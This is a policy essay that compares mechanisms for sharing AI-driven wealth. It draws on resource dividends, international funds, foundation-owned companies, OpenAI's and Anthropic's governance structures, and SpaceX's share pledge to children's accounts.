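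Researchers who were already following children in the area when the casino opened could compare Cherokee families with neighbours who received no payments. In a 2010 paper, Randall Akee and colleagues found that an extra $4,000 a year for the poorest families led to about one more year of schooling for their children by age 21, and to fewer minor crimes. The payments were not assigned at random, so other effects of the casino, such as new jobs, could explain some of the difference, though the researchers adjusted for parents' employment.

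The arrangement gets its money from a single business, which closed for about two months at the start of the pandemic. Whoever sets the rules also decides who is a member. Every new member lowers the payment to the others, so members have a financial reason to keep membership small. A global dividend that counted every living person would avoid this problem, but a national one would raise the same question about immigrants.

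### New accounts and grants

Kazakhstan and Guyana have begun sharing resource income more recently. Since 2024, Kazakhstan has credited children with half of the average yearly investment income of its National Fund, which holds oil money. About 6.9 million children each received roughly $100 in the first year and $130 in the second. They can withdraw the money once they turn 18, but only for housing or education.

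Kazakhstan averages the National Fund's income over 18 years, so one bad year has little effect. Eighteen deposits of $130 come to only $2,340 before any investment return, and nobody under 18 can vote to defend them. The government also withdraws several times as much from the fund for its own budget as it credits to children. The United States has also started accounts for children, partly with donated money.

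Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, has no formula for its cash grants. In October 2024 the president announced a grant of 200,000 Guyanese dollars for each household, then changed it within days to 100,000 (about $480) for each adult citizen. The governing party won an election in September 2025, and the 2026 budget included a second grant of the same size. A government can start such payments quickly, because it needs only a budget and a list of adults, and it can stop them just as quickly. Guyana's oil fund has legal limits on withdrawals, but parliament raised them in 2024. Neither country's scheme is old enough to provide much evidence of durability.

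### Theft from 1MDB

Malaysia's government set up 1MDB in 2009 as a state investment company, with Prime Minister Najib Razak as chair of its board of advisers. It mostly borrowed money instead of saving public income, and its debt included $6.5 billion in bonds that Goldman Sachs arranged in 2012 and 2013. The US Justice Department says senior officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion between 2009 and 2015. They sent it through companies with names resembling those of real business partners and spent it on purchases including a yacht, property and paintings. About $681 million reached Najib's personal bank account.

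People who might have stopped the theft lost their positions. 1MDB replaced two audit firms when they questioned its accounts. In 2015, as investigators closed in, Najib dismissed the attorney general. The government then classified the state auditor's report on the fund as an official secret. Voters removed Najib's coalition in 2018, and the next government released the report and prosecuted Najib. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in the main 1MDB case in December 2025, on top of an earlier sentence. He denies wrongdoing.

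Norway's arrangement would have made a theft like the one from Malaysia's 1MDB much harder, because Norway's fund publishes every holding and nobody in the finance ministry can send money to a private company. 1MDB also paid no dividend, so citizens had no missing payment to alert them. When Alaska cut its dividend, every household noticed within months, but Malaysians lost billions for years and had to learn of it from journalists and foreign prosecutors.

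### Shares for everyone in Russia and Czechoslovakia

Russia and Czechoslovakia tried a form of universal basic capital in the 1990s, when they privatised thousands of state companies. The results depended heavily on how people could use what they received.

From October 1992 Russia gave about 148 million people a voucher each, with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Holders could exchange it for shares at auction, put it in an investment fund or sell it. Inflation soon made 10,000 roubles worth little, and vouchers sold for a few dollars in early 1993 and around $20 near the end of the scheme in 1994. Even at $20, all the vouchers together were worth about $3 billion, a tiny price for much of Russia's industry. Many people sold their vouchers immediately, and others put theirs in investment funds that later vanished.

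Managers and workers could also buy 51% of their own company on easy terms, and most companies chose this option. Managers then bought out the workers or kept them from voting against management. The best-known oligarchs owe much of their wealth to the "loans for shares" deals of 1995 and 1996. In these deals, the government pledged stakes in oil and metal companies to favoured banks, failed to repay the loans and let the banks' owners acquire the stakes cheaply. Vouchers therefore do not deserve all the blame Yelizarova gives them, though they had already left ordinary Russians with few shares and little influence.

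In 1992, adults in Czechoslovakia could buy a book of 1,000 voucher points for about a week's average wage and bid the points for shares in particular companies. They could not sell their vouchers. About 8.5 million people took part, many after a businessman, Viktor Kožený, advertised that his Harvard funds (unconnected with the university) would repay them tenfold. Participants handed about 70% of the points in the first round to investment funds like his.

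The funds became the real owners of the companies. Banks in which the state still held large stakes ran several of the biggest funds and also lent to the companies those funds controlled, so they had little reason to force a failing company to change. Some managers sold a company's assets cheaply to their own firms, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. The country had no independent securities regulator until 1998. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence. Even so, the Czech scheme spread ownership more widely than the Russian one for a few years.

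Growiec and colleagues propose a ban on selling basic capital. This would have helped Russians who sold a voucher for the price of a few meals, but not Czechs, who could not sell their vouchers and still lost control to the people who pooled them. Most recipients of AI shares would also want somebody to manage them, so a scheme would need low-cost funds with no business ties to the companies they own, a regulator in place before the first shares are distributed, and a way for owners to move their money or direct how their shares are voted.

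### Why some of them lasted

Rules that were hard to change protected only what they covered. Alaska's constitution has stopped politicians from spending the fund's principal for 50 years, but it doesn't protect the dividend, which has shrunk. Writing the dividend into the constitution would have kept payments up, but it would also have forced lawmakers to cut services or introduce taxes when oil revenue collapsed. A fixed formula is safest when the payment can fall along with the fund's long-run income. Protecting a share of the fund's value would therefore work better than guaranteeing a fixed amount of money, which can become unaffordable in bad times or, as in Iran, worthless after enough inflation.

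Published accounts helped more against theft than against legal cuts. Alaskans could calculate to the dollar how much the veto cost them, but they still lost the money. Malaysians could not work out their losses, and the theft continued until outsiders exposed it.

Hammond's idea that dividend recipients would protect the fund seems partly right. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of Alaskan voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government, which probably delayed such spending for years. Since 2016 they have kept the dividend but not at its full size, perhaps because many of them also want the money spent on schools. Having many recipients protects a fund less well when they want payments before the revenue arrives, as happened in Mongolia.

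The cases differ most clearly in their source of income. Norway spends a share of its whole fund and Alaska's formula averages income over five years, so neither had to stop drawing on its fund when oil prices fell. Mongolia was spending mining revenue before it arrived. AI gains could be even less steady than oil revenue, because a developer can lose its lead to a rival within months, and a fund that held only one company's shares would have no other income. Selling some of the shares early and buying a broad mix of assets would protect the dividend but give up part of the gain if that company came out ahead.

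## International funds

Alaska, Norway and Mongolia each had their own resources to sell, but most countries have no AI developer. A fund that shared AI gains with citizens of those countries would have to work across borders. Such a fund might also appeal to people who distrust their own government, but its independence would depend on who pays in, who governs it and who distributes the money.

### Four proposals

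The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund in which everyone born on Earth would own a share, and which would pay the most vulnerable people first. Yelizarova suggests that the fund could acquire stakes in AI companies early, that AI developers could require large employers that automate many jobs to pay into it as a condition of using advanced models, or that governments could tax AI profits and pass on part of the revenue. The fund would depend on AI developers to collect the employer payments, and they could end those payments by dropping the requirement from their contracts. Neither text settles who would run the fund.

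In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues consider several ways to share AI gains internationally. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, though only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. AI developers and the states that host them could instead finance a global fund that makes grants, or a group of governments could run the AI Growth Bond, which would hold shares in AI companies. Payments through local governments raise fears of political interference, but if outsiders decide how to distribute money within a country, people may fairly question their right to do so. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use the money to pressure weaker ones.

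*A purpose-driven global fund for scaling digital cash transfers* (Lawson and Stewart, 2023) sets out a much more detailed plan. Lawson is the minister behind Togo's Novissi programme, and Stewart advises GiveDirectly. They led a working group convened by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Rockefeller Foundation. They estimate that a single payment of $550 would often end an adult's extreme poverty within ten years. Paying 250 to 300 million adults, with a second round for the poorest, would cost $150 billion to $200 billion, or $15 billion to $20 billion a year for a decade. The plan does not mention AI gains, but the $156 billion that Anthropic's fund, staff pledges and company matches could provide would cover its lowest cost estimate.

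Lawson and Stewart's fund would have a board of up to 20 members with one vote each. Recipient countries would have five to seven seats and donor countries three to five, and academics, development banks, the UN, civil society and the mobile money industry would share the rest. Governments would apply for money and design their own payments. The suggested criteria favour countries that already have digital identity systems, lists of poor households and a budget for the programme, so people under the worst governments would probably have to wait. Brookings' *Digital infrastructure priorities for scaling cash transfers toward ending extreme poverty* cites Nigeria, where about 70 million people live in extreme poverty. The country's cash programme had reached 5 million households by late 2024 but struggled to reach the poorest, who often lacked digital IDs and bank account numbers.

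The most ambitious plan comes from economists linked to the World Inequality Lab in Paris. The Global Justice Project's *Chapter 2. How to Get There* proposes a Global Justice Fund with an annual income of 8% to 10% of world output until 2060. Foreign aid and all international organisations now receive less than 0.4% combined. Most early revenue would come from a yearly tax on wealth above about €1.1 million, rising to 20% for people with more than about €550 million. Owners, including the founders of AI developers, could pay by handing over shares in their companies each year. The fund would invest much of its early revenue and by 2035 hold assets worth 60% of a year's world output, about 40 times as much as Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

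This money would go to governments, not directly to individuals. Each government would receive an equal amount per inhabitant if it met targets for climate, health, education and inequality. According to the Global Justice Project's *Chapter 3. The Global Justice Platform*, budget decisions would need the support of 55% of countries with 60% of the world's population, and national governments would choose the delegates. India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan, with about 41% of the world's people, could therefore together block any decision. The United States, with about 4%, would have little say over a fund to which its richest residents contributed heavily, which gives it a reason not to join.

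| Proposal | Who pays in | Who governs | Who pays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Trust | AI companies, employers that automate, or taxpayers | Undecided | The fund, to individuals |
| Dennis and colleagues' global fund | AI developers and the states that host them | Undecided, possibly a group of governments | Undecided |
| Lawson and Stewart's cash fund | Donor states, foundations, rich individuals and investors | A mixed board, with the most seats for recipient countries | Recipient governments, to individuals |
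| Global Justice Fund | The richest 1% to 2% of people | National governments | National governments, mainly as services and investment |

The Windfall Trust would bypass governments the most, but its plan gives the least detail about who would be in charge. The two plans with detailed voting rules both rely on governments to deliver the benefits. Governments would appoint the Global Justice Fund's delegates, but few participants in the Global Dialogues survey wanted governments to appoint a global fund's council.

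### The Global Fund and Gavi

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which opened in 2002, has had a mixed board for longer than most international funds. Donors hold ten of its 20 votes, including one for private foundations and one for companies. Recipient governments, charities and people affected by the diseases hold the other ten. A decision needs two-thirds of each group, so four members of either group can block it, but no single government can.

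In February 2026 the Global Fund's board apparently outvoted the United States, its largest donor. Djoko Kamgain's *Global Fund Board’s 54th Meeting* cites anonymous sources who said the United States did not support a set of special investments, some of which pay for human rights work that the Trump administration dislikes. The board approved the investments and set aside $260 million, but labelled some of the priorities "unfunded" for lack of money.

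The fund can also work around a government that misuses its grants. In 2008 Zimbabwe's central bank spent $7.3 million of the fund's money on other things. The government returned the money under pressure, and the fund then sent its grants through the UN Development Programme instead of Zimbabwean state bodies. The switch kept treatment going, which cutting off the country would not have done.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has an inspector general who reports to the board, investigates theft and publishes the findings. In 2011 the Associated Press used these reports to show that officials had misspent as much as two-thirds of some grants. The fund replied that it was demanding the return of $34 million of the $13 billion it had paid out, or about 0.3%. However, its investigators had examined only a small part of its spending. Germany and Sweden held back contributions.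 A fund that hid its losses might have kept those donors for longer, so the founders of a new fund would do well to warn donors and the public that honest audits will find theft.

The Global Fund (2026) estimates that its partnership has helped save 72 million lives. That estimate comes from models and includes work that governments and other donors paid for, so it does not measure what the fund achieved alone. It is still far better evidence of delivery than any proposed AI fund can offer.

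Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries and is the model for Lawson and Stewart's fund, has helped to vaccinate more than a billion children since 2000. Its board has included vaccine manufacturers, who sell to the programmes it funds, alongside governments, UN agencies, the Gates Foundation and independent members with no stake in the business. Members must stay out of decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. Manufacturers know a lot about supply, and an AI developer could likewise cite its expertise to argue for a seat on the board of a fund that held its shares. The developer's conflict would be harder to contain, because it would affect nearly everything the fund did, from voting the shares to deciding when to sell them.

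### Oil-for-Food

Between 1996 and 2003, the UN allowed Iraq, which was under sanctions, to sell oil if the money went into a UN-controlled account that paid for food, medicine and other approved goods. Keeping the money from Saddam Hussein's officials seems a good way to help people whose government isn't trusted. But to secure Iraq's agreement, the UN let the government choose who bought the oil and who supplied the goods.

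From 2000 the Iraqi government routinely demanded kickbacks, usually of about 10%. A supplier whose goods were worth $100 would charge the UN account $110 and pass $10 to the government. The accounts showed an approved purchase at the approved price, so a check on whether the money had gone to the right supplier would have found nothing wrong.

An independent inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reported in 2005 that Iraq had sold $64.2 billion of oil and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. Its government had illicitly collected $229 million in surcharges on oil and $1.55 billion in kickbacks on goods, about $1.8 billion in total. More than 2,200 companies had paid the kickbacks, which came to about 4.5% of the spending on goods. The inquiry also concluded that the UN official in charge of the programme had received about $147,000 from oil deals, which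 he denied.

A committee of the 15 states on the UN Security Council oversaw the contracts, but few members had a strong reason to object to abuses. They looked mainly for goods with military uses and did little about inflated prices. Some also tolerated oil smuggling outside the programme because it benefited friendly countries bordering Iraq, such as Jordan and Turkey. The smuggling earned Iraq several times as much as the kickbacks did.

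Leakage was still lower than in most national programmes that auditors have examined, and the programme fed most of the population. A cash dividend would be less exposed to this method, since a fund that sends everyone the same published amount has no suppliers to overpay. The fund would still have contracts with payment companies, and a government that could choose the company might demand a kickback from it.

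### Sharing that is deferred or voluntary

A 1982 treaty declared the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, "the common heritage of mankind". The International Seabed Authority, which opened in Jamaica in 1994, licenses exploration there and is supposed to share the income from mining among states. It has issued about 30 exploration contracts, but nobody has begun commercial mining under its rules, so it has had no mining income to share.

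In the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states agreed to share the proceeds of deep-sea mining long before any money was at stake, much as AI developers would commit to sharing future profits under the Windfall Clause. Rich countries objected to the convention's limits on production and its compulsory sharing of mining technology, and a 1994 agreement dropped both before any payments were made. Most of those countries then joined, but the United States has never ratified the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, which would let companies bypass the International Seabed Authority, the body that regulates such mining under the convention.

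The Cali Fund opened in February 2025 under the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). It invites companies that use free genetic data from plants, animals and microbes to develop medicines, cosmetics and seeds to pay 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. Half the money goes to indigenous peoples and local communities. According to the CBD, the sectors asked to pay include AI services that use this data. The fund's rationale is similar to Yelizarova's argument that AI developers owe everyone something because they built on shared human knowledge.

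The designers of the UN biodiversity fund said it might raise $1 billion a year. By October 2026, it had received $7,085 from three companies, and two more had pledged $3,571, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). One expert quoted in the article said a company will ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. No country had passed a law to encourage payment. Companies also wanted safeguards on how the fund would use their money and assurance that they would not have to pay twice.

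The payers have also tried to change the rules. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that an international drug industry group called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The group told journalists that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies discover medicines. Some of these complaints may be fair, but a fund that depends on voluntary payments has little power to refuse its payers' demands, even bad ones.

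Governments met in Armenia in October 2026 to review the fund. The CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision put forward by the meeting's president, would keep the suggested rates and set up a working group to report to the next summit, due in 2028. The fund could pay out before then only if it reached $150 million, which would take more than 30,000 years at its pace so far. The draft also allows direct payments to institutions that indigenous peoples choose, but only in line with national law, so a hostile government could still obstruct them.

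The Cali Fund has been running for only twenty months, and AI developers have promised far more to charity than drug companies have paid into it. But its difficulties support the assumption in Bova and colleagues' model that a windfall clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Compulsory levies have done better. France introduced a tax on airline tickets in 2006, mainly to buy medicines for poor countries through the agency Unitaid, and the tax has raised more than a billion euros. The money was reliable because a state collected it, so an international fund financed this way would still depend on governments.

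### When a few states pay

The United States paused most foreign aid in January 2025. By March it had cancelled 83% of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, which it closed in July. In January 2026 it left the World Health Organization, which has cut its two-year budget by about a fifth. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies.

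Mixed boards gave the funds little protection against cuts by donor governments. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the United States would give Gavi no more money until it changed its approach to vaccine safety. The United States still pledged $4.6 billion to the Global Fund in November 2025, down from $6 billion three years earlier. Britain and Germany also pledged less. Pledges at the November meeting came to $11.34 billion, compared with $15.7 billion in the previous round, although some donors had yet to announce theirs.

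The Global Fund cut $1.43 billion from grants it had already approved. For 2026 to 2028 it has about $10.5 billion to allocate to countries, roughly a fifth less than in the previous three years. Ibrahim judges in *The Global Fund at a Crossroads* that the new money is substantial but not enough to maintain current approaches. Services have held up so far. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria* that countries the fund supports put over a million more people on HIV treatment.

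The cuts came from several donors at once, so having many donors protects a fund less than it seems to. Donors face the same recessions and elections, and one large withdrawal can make others feel freer to follow. Environmental funding is under similar pressure. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that delegates in Armenia pointed to a 27% decline for 2026 to 2030, and that rich countries missed their target of giving developing countries at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025.

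A fund that owned its assets would not have to ask donors for money every three years. At Norway's withdrawal rate of 3%, Lawson and Stewart's programme would need a fund of $500 billion to $670 billion to pay $15 billion to $20 billion a year indefinitely. At the same rate, Anthropic's $156 billion would support about $4.7 billion a year. Building up a large fund means paying people less at first, as the Global Justice Fund would. The custodian must also be based in some country, and that country's government could freeze its accounts.

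### The same governments again

The main objection to international funds is that they answer to the governments that people already distrust. Ministers or their delegates sit on the boards, and the money often goes through national ministries. The objection is strongest where larger contributions bring more votes. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, find that around 70% of World Bank and IMF funds go to countries aligned with the G7, a group of rich democracies that holds many of the votes in both institutions. They find no such pattern in more democratic bodies such as the UN. This fits their argument that large contributors use their votes to steer money towards preferred partners, but it does not prove that votes cause the difference, because the institutions also do different work.

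Defenders of international funds argue that a mixed board and independent auditors dilute the influence of any one government. The Global Fund's record largely supports this. Its board overruled its biggest donor, its inspector general embarrassed recipient governments, and its managers stopped working through Zimbabwe's state bodies but kept helping Zimbabweans. For people who mainly fear theft by their own officials, such a fund would be a real improvement on the finance ministry. The Oil-for-Food Programme also had many governments on its committee, but it let the government under suspicion, Iraq's, choose the contractors.

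Even when its votes are diluted, however, a government that loses a vote can still stop paying. An AI developer that supplied most of a fund's income would have the same power, even without a seat on the board. It would have less of this power if it had already given the fund shares, though their dividends and value would still depend on the company. A fund could limit this dependence by accepting shares from several developers and not giving larger contributors extra votes.

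## Corporate trusts, foundations and company pledges

An AI developer can share its wealth without waiting for a tax or a treaty by giving shares to a trust, a foundation or the public. The recipient's gains depend on the rights attached to the shares. An ordinary share entitles its owner to dividends, the proceeds from selling it, and a vote for the directors who oversee the company. But companies can issue different classes of share, so that one owner has most of the votes while others have most of the financial value.

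A custodian with a claim on the company's money but few votes can pay people, but it can't stop the company from keeping its profits for decades. If it has only votes, it can replace the directors but has nothing to distribute. Holding both creates a conflict of interest, because a decision that costs the company money, such as delaying a risky product, also reduces what the custodian can pay out.

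### Novo Nordisk, Wellcome and Hershey

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk through a holding company, but has about 77% of the votes because some of its shares carry extra votes. Its charter forbids it from selling those shares. In October 2025, after the company had lost more than half its market value, the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how many directors to replace. The board's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company's board.

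The foundation clearly controls Novo Nordisk, but Sørensen, who now leads both, was the company's chief executive for 16 years. The foundation gives away about 10 billion kroner ($1.5 billion) a year, mostly for science and health, but most of its wealth still depends on Novo Nordisk's value. A 2018 study by Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations survive longer than other companies and change managers less often. Foundation ownership may not be the cause, because founders may have left mainly strong companies to foundations.

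The Wellcome Trust in Britain gave up control of the drug company that funded it. Henry Wellcome, who died in 1936, left the whole company to trustees, who were to spend the income on medical research. For the next 50 years the company was the trust's only source of income, and in weak years the trust had little to spend. It sold about a quarter of the company in 1986 and more in 1992. In 1995 it agreed to sell the rest to a rival, Glaxo, although the company's managers had not wanted the deal. The trust now has more than £35 billion in a wide range of investments and spends over £1 billion a year. It no longer depends on the company, but it also lost any say in how the company was run, and Glaxo soon closed Wellcome's main British laboratory.

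Trustees of the Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania tried to do the same in 2002. The trust, which pays for a school for poor children, held about 31% of the shares and 77% of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company. This stake made up more than half of the trust's assets. When the trustees looked for a buyer, workers and townspeople protested. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to halt the sale temporarily. The trustees then voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley.

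The beneficiaries of an American charity usually cannot sue its trustees, so the attorney general acts for them. In a 2008 paper, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate that stopping the company's sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. On that estimate, the attorney general left the school poorer, despite being responsible for protecting it, while the town, where the voters lived, kept its factory. A government can therefore still influence a trust that is independent of its company.

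### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. To raise money, it created a company under its control in 2019. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Later investors had caps too, and anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Like the Windfall Clause, the cap was easy to accept because the profits it applied to seemed remote.

In May 2025 Sam Altman told staff that the profit cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a market with many strong companies. That October OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant for more shares if the share price rises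 more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether the nonprofit lost by the exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps of all investors and staff add up to C, and they are paid before the nonprofit. If the company is worth V, the nonprofit would have had V − C under the old rules, or nothing if V is below C. Under the new ones it has 0.26 × V. The old rules are better for it when

V − C > 0.26 × V, or V > C ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 × C

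OpenAI has not published a full list of its caps, so the table uses an invented total of $1 trillion. The table also leaves out the warrant.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

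The nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became extremely successful, in exchange for a large, immediate claim that has value even if the company is only moderately successful. The warrant returns some of what it gave up, but only above a share price that would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Sales of new shares to investors will also reduce the Foundation's 26% stake unless it buys some. This is a loss for anyone who wants a fund to collect the gains if AI makes one company enormously rich. OpenAI renegotiated its promise rather than breaking it outright. It did so years before any investor had come near the cap, and the nonprofit's own board approved the new terms.

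### Control of the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

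The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the new plan after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. The Foundation's special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission or sell the business. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

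On paper this is more power than Novo Nordisk's foundation has, but under the agreement signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the OpenAI Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares whenever it chooses. The board must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a sale of control or a change of mission, but he has no veto under the agreement and would have to go to court to stop either one.

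Mostly the same people also run both organisations. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all but Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. When the Foundation decides whether to sell shares or how much staff time to request from the company, most of its directors also have a duty to the company. California's remedy is yearly training on these duties, which the company's compliance chief helps to give.

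Delaware gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, as a director. He attends the company's board only as an observer. Two months earlier the Foundation had added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

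Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the control held by OpenAI's nonprofit "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). One strong counterexample is the nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were on their way out. The board had the legal power to act but could not keep the company running without the people it had angered, and special shares would not have changed that.

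The attorneys general are the outside check that has worked so far. Without them, the Foundation would have lost control of OpenAI. But their interests differ somewhat from humanity's. The California agreement opens with praise for OpenAI's jobs and tax payments, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state. Hershey's neighbours had a similar advantage over the schoolchildren its trust was meant to serve. Neither state's conditions set a minimum for how much the Foundation must give away or specify who should benefit.

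### What the Foundation has given

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with assets worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which divides the total into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets.

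That comparison is harsh, because the Foundation had received its shares only in October. Spending has grown since. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), Taylor expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. By December it had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Even so, $1 billion is 0.6% of its assets. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the Foundation, but it does not count as a private foundation. It has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Taylor announced this plan in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) without giving a timetable.

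According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, most of the $41 million went to 208 community organisations in the United States. Other money is for research on Alzheimer's disease, public health data, biological threats and the safety of AI models. Some of this could do people more good than a payment would. If the Foundation sold everything and divided the proceeds equally, each person in the world would get about $20. If it instead withdrew 3% a year, as Norway does, it could pay each person about 61 cents a year for ever. But nobody outside the Foundation can demand a payment or vote out its directors.

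The Foundation draws on OpenAI for staff as well as money. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its AI resilience programme, and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, leads its work with nonprofits. The company must also supply research, products and employees for free when the Foundation reasonably asks. This helps a young charity grow quickly, but it also means the Foundation would have to study the harms of AI, and pay for independent tests of AI models, with help from the company that has most to lose from bad findings.

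### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic almost completely separated voting power from financial interest. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which pay no dividend and cannot be sold but let the trust elect directors. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trust would choose one of five directors at first and a majority within four years. By spring 2026, directors chosen by the trust made up a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

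The trust still elects directors now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Someone who bought shares in November 2026 has a claim on Anthropic's profits but cannot take over the trust's board seats by buying more. This is a stronger defence against shareholders than most listed companies have. But under the 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the right to enforce the trust's terms in court belonged to the company and large, long-standing shareholders. The trust has a purpose and no named beneficiaries, so an ordinary person who thought the trustees had failed would have no standing to sue.

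The trust does not distribute money. It has no income, keeps no list of recipients and holds no shares it could sell. Anthropic's charitable fund, the similarly named Public Benefit Fund, is a separate body. The directors the trust chooses could vote to give away some of Anthropic's profits, but they also have a legal duty to weigh shareholders' financial interests. The trust could therefore at most influence whether Anthropic shares its gains, by choosing directors who favour doing so.

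The trustees' independence also depends on finding qualified people with no industry ties, and there are few of them. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### SpaceX shares for American children

A company can also give shares to people directly instead of through a trust, which is a form of universal basic capital. The first large attempt is under way in the United States and uses Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that the government launched on July 4, 2026. On November 25, SpaceX pledged one newly issued share to every "currently active" account, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, pledged to match it from his own holding. At that day's closing price of $127.44, two shares were worth about $255. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, calculates that the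 gift would be worth almost $18 billion if all of the nearly 70 million accounts qualified.

SpaceX has not explained what "active" means. The Treasury opened more than 60 million of the accounts automatically, and a parent has to verify their identity and claim an account before managing it. Musk himself made a broader promise of two shares to "every child in America" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). The size of the gift varies sevenfold depending on the definition.

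| Possible meaning of "active" | Accounts | Value of two shares each |
|---|---|---|
| Every account created | Nearly 70 million | $17.8 billion |
| Accounts that hold money | About 27 million | $6.9 billion |
| Accounts that families opened themselves | Under 10 million | Up to $2.5 billion |

Claimed accounts would be a fourth possibility, and their number is changing fast. In October, parents claimed fewer than 1% of the automatic accounts in the first week (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids*). In the first week of December, after the pledge, they claimed 3 million, according to Brad Gerstner, an investor who campaigns for the accounts (Tronco, 2026, *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts*). On December 6, Musk urged parents to claim the accounts and said he hoped SpaceX would distribute the first shares within about a week.

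SpaceX's half will cost the company no cash. Adding 70 million new shares to the existing 13.58 billion reduces everyone else's ownership by about 0.5%, so an investor with $10,000 of shares gives up roughly $50. Musk owns about 45% of the company, so he bears close to half of this cost. He agreed not to sell or transfer his stock for 366 days after SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June, so he expects to hand over his matching shares in June 2027.

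The pledge should do well on leakage, one of the four tests, because the shares go straight into accounts in the children's names, with no district office or village official to take a cut. The main danger is probably that impostors will claim children's accounts, as thieves claimed unemployment benefits during the pandemic. No audit of the accounts can yet show how often that happens.

Reach is the weakest point within the United States, unless children with unclaimed accounts also receive shares. A parent who has no smartphone or distrusts the government is less likely to claim an account, and the child may miss the shares. In July the White House's *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony* (2026) reported that more than 86% of requests for accounts came from families earning under $200,000 a year. Most American families earn less than that, so the figure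 is little evidence that poor families are signing up. Children without a Social Security number are ineligible, as are all adults, including those most likely to lose work to AI. The roughly 72 million children in the United States are less than 1% of the world's population.

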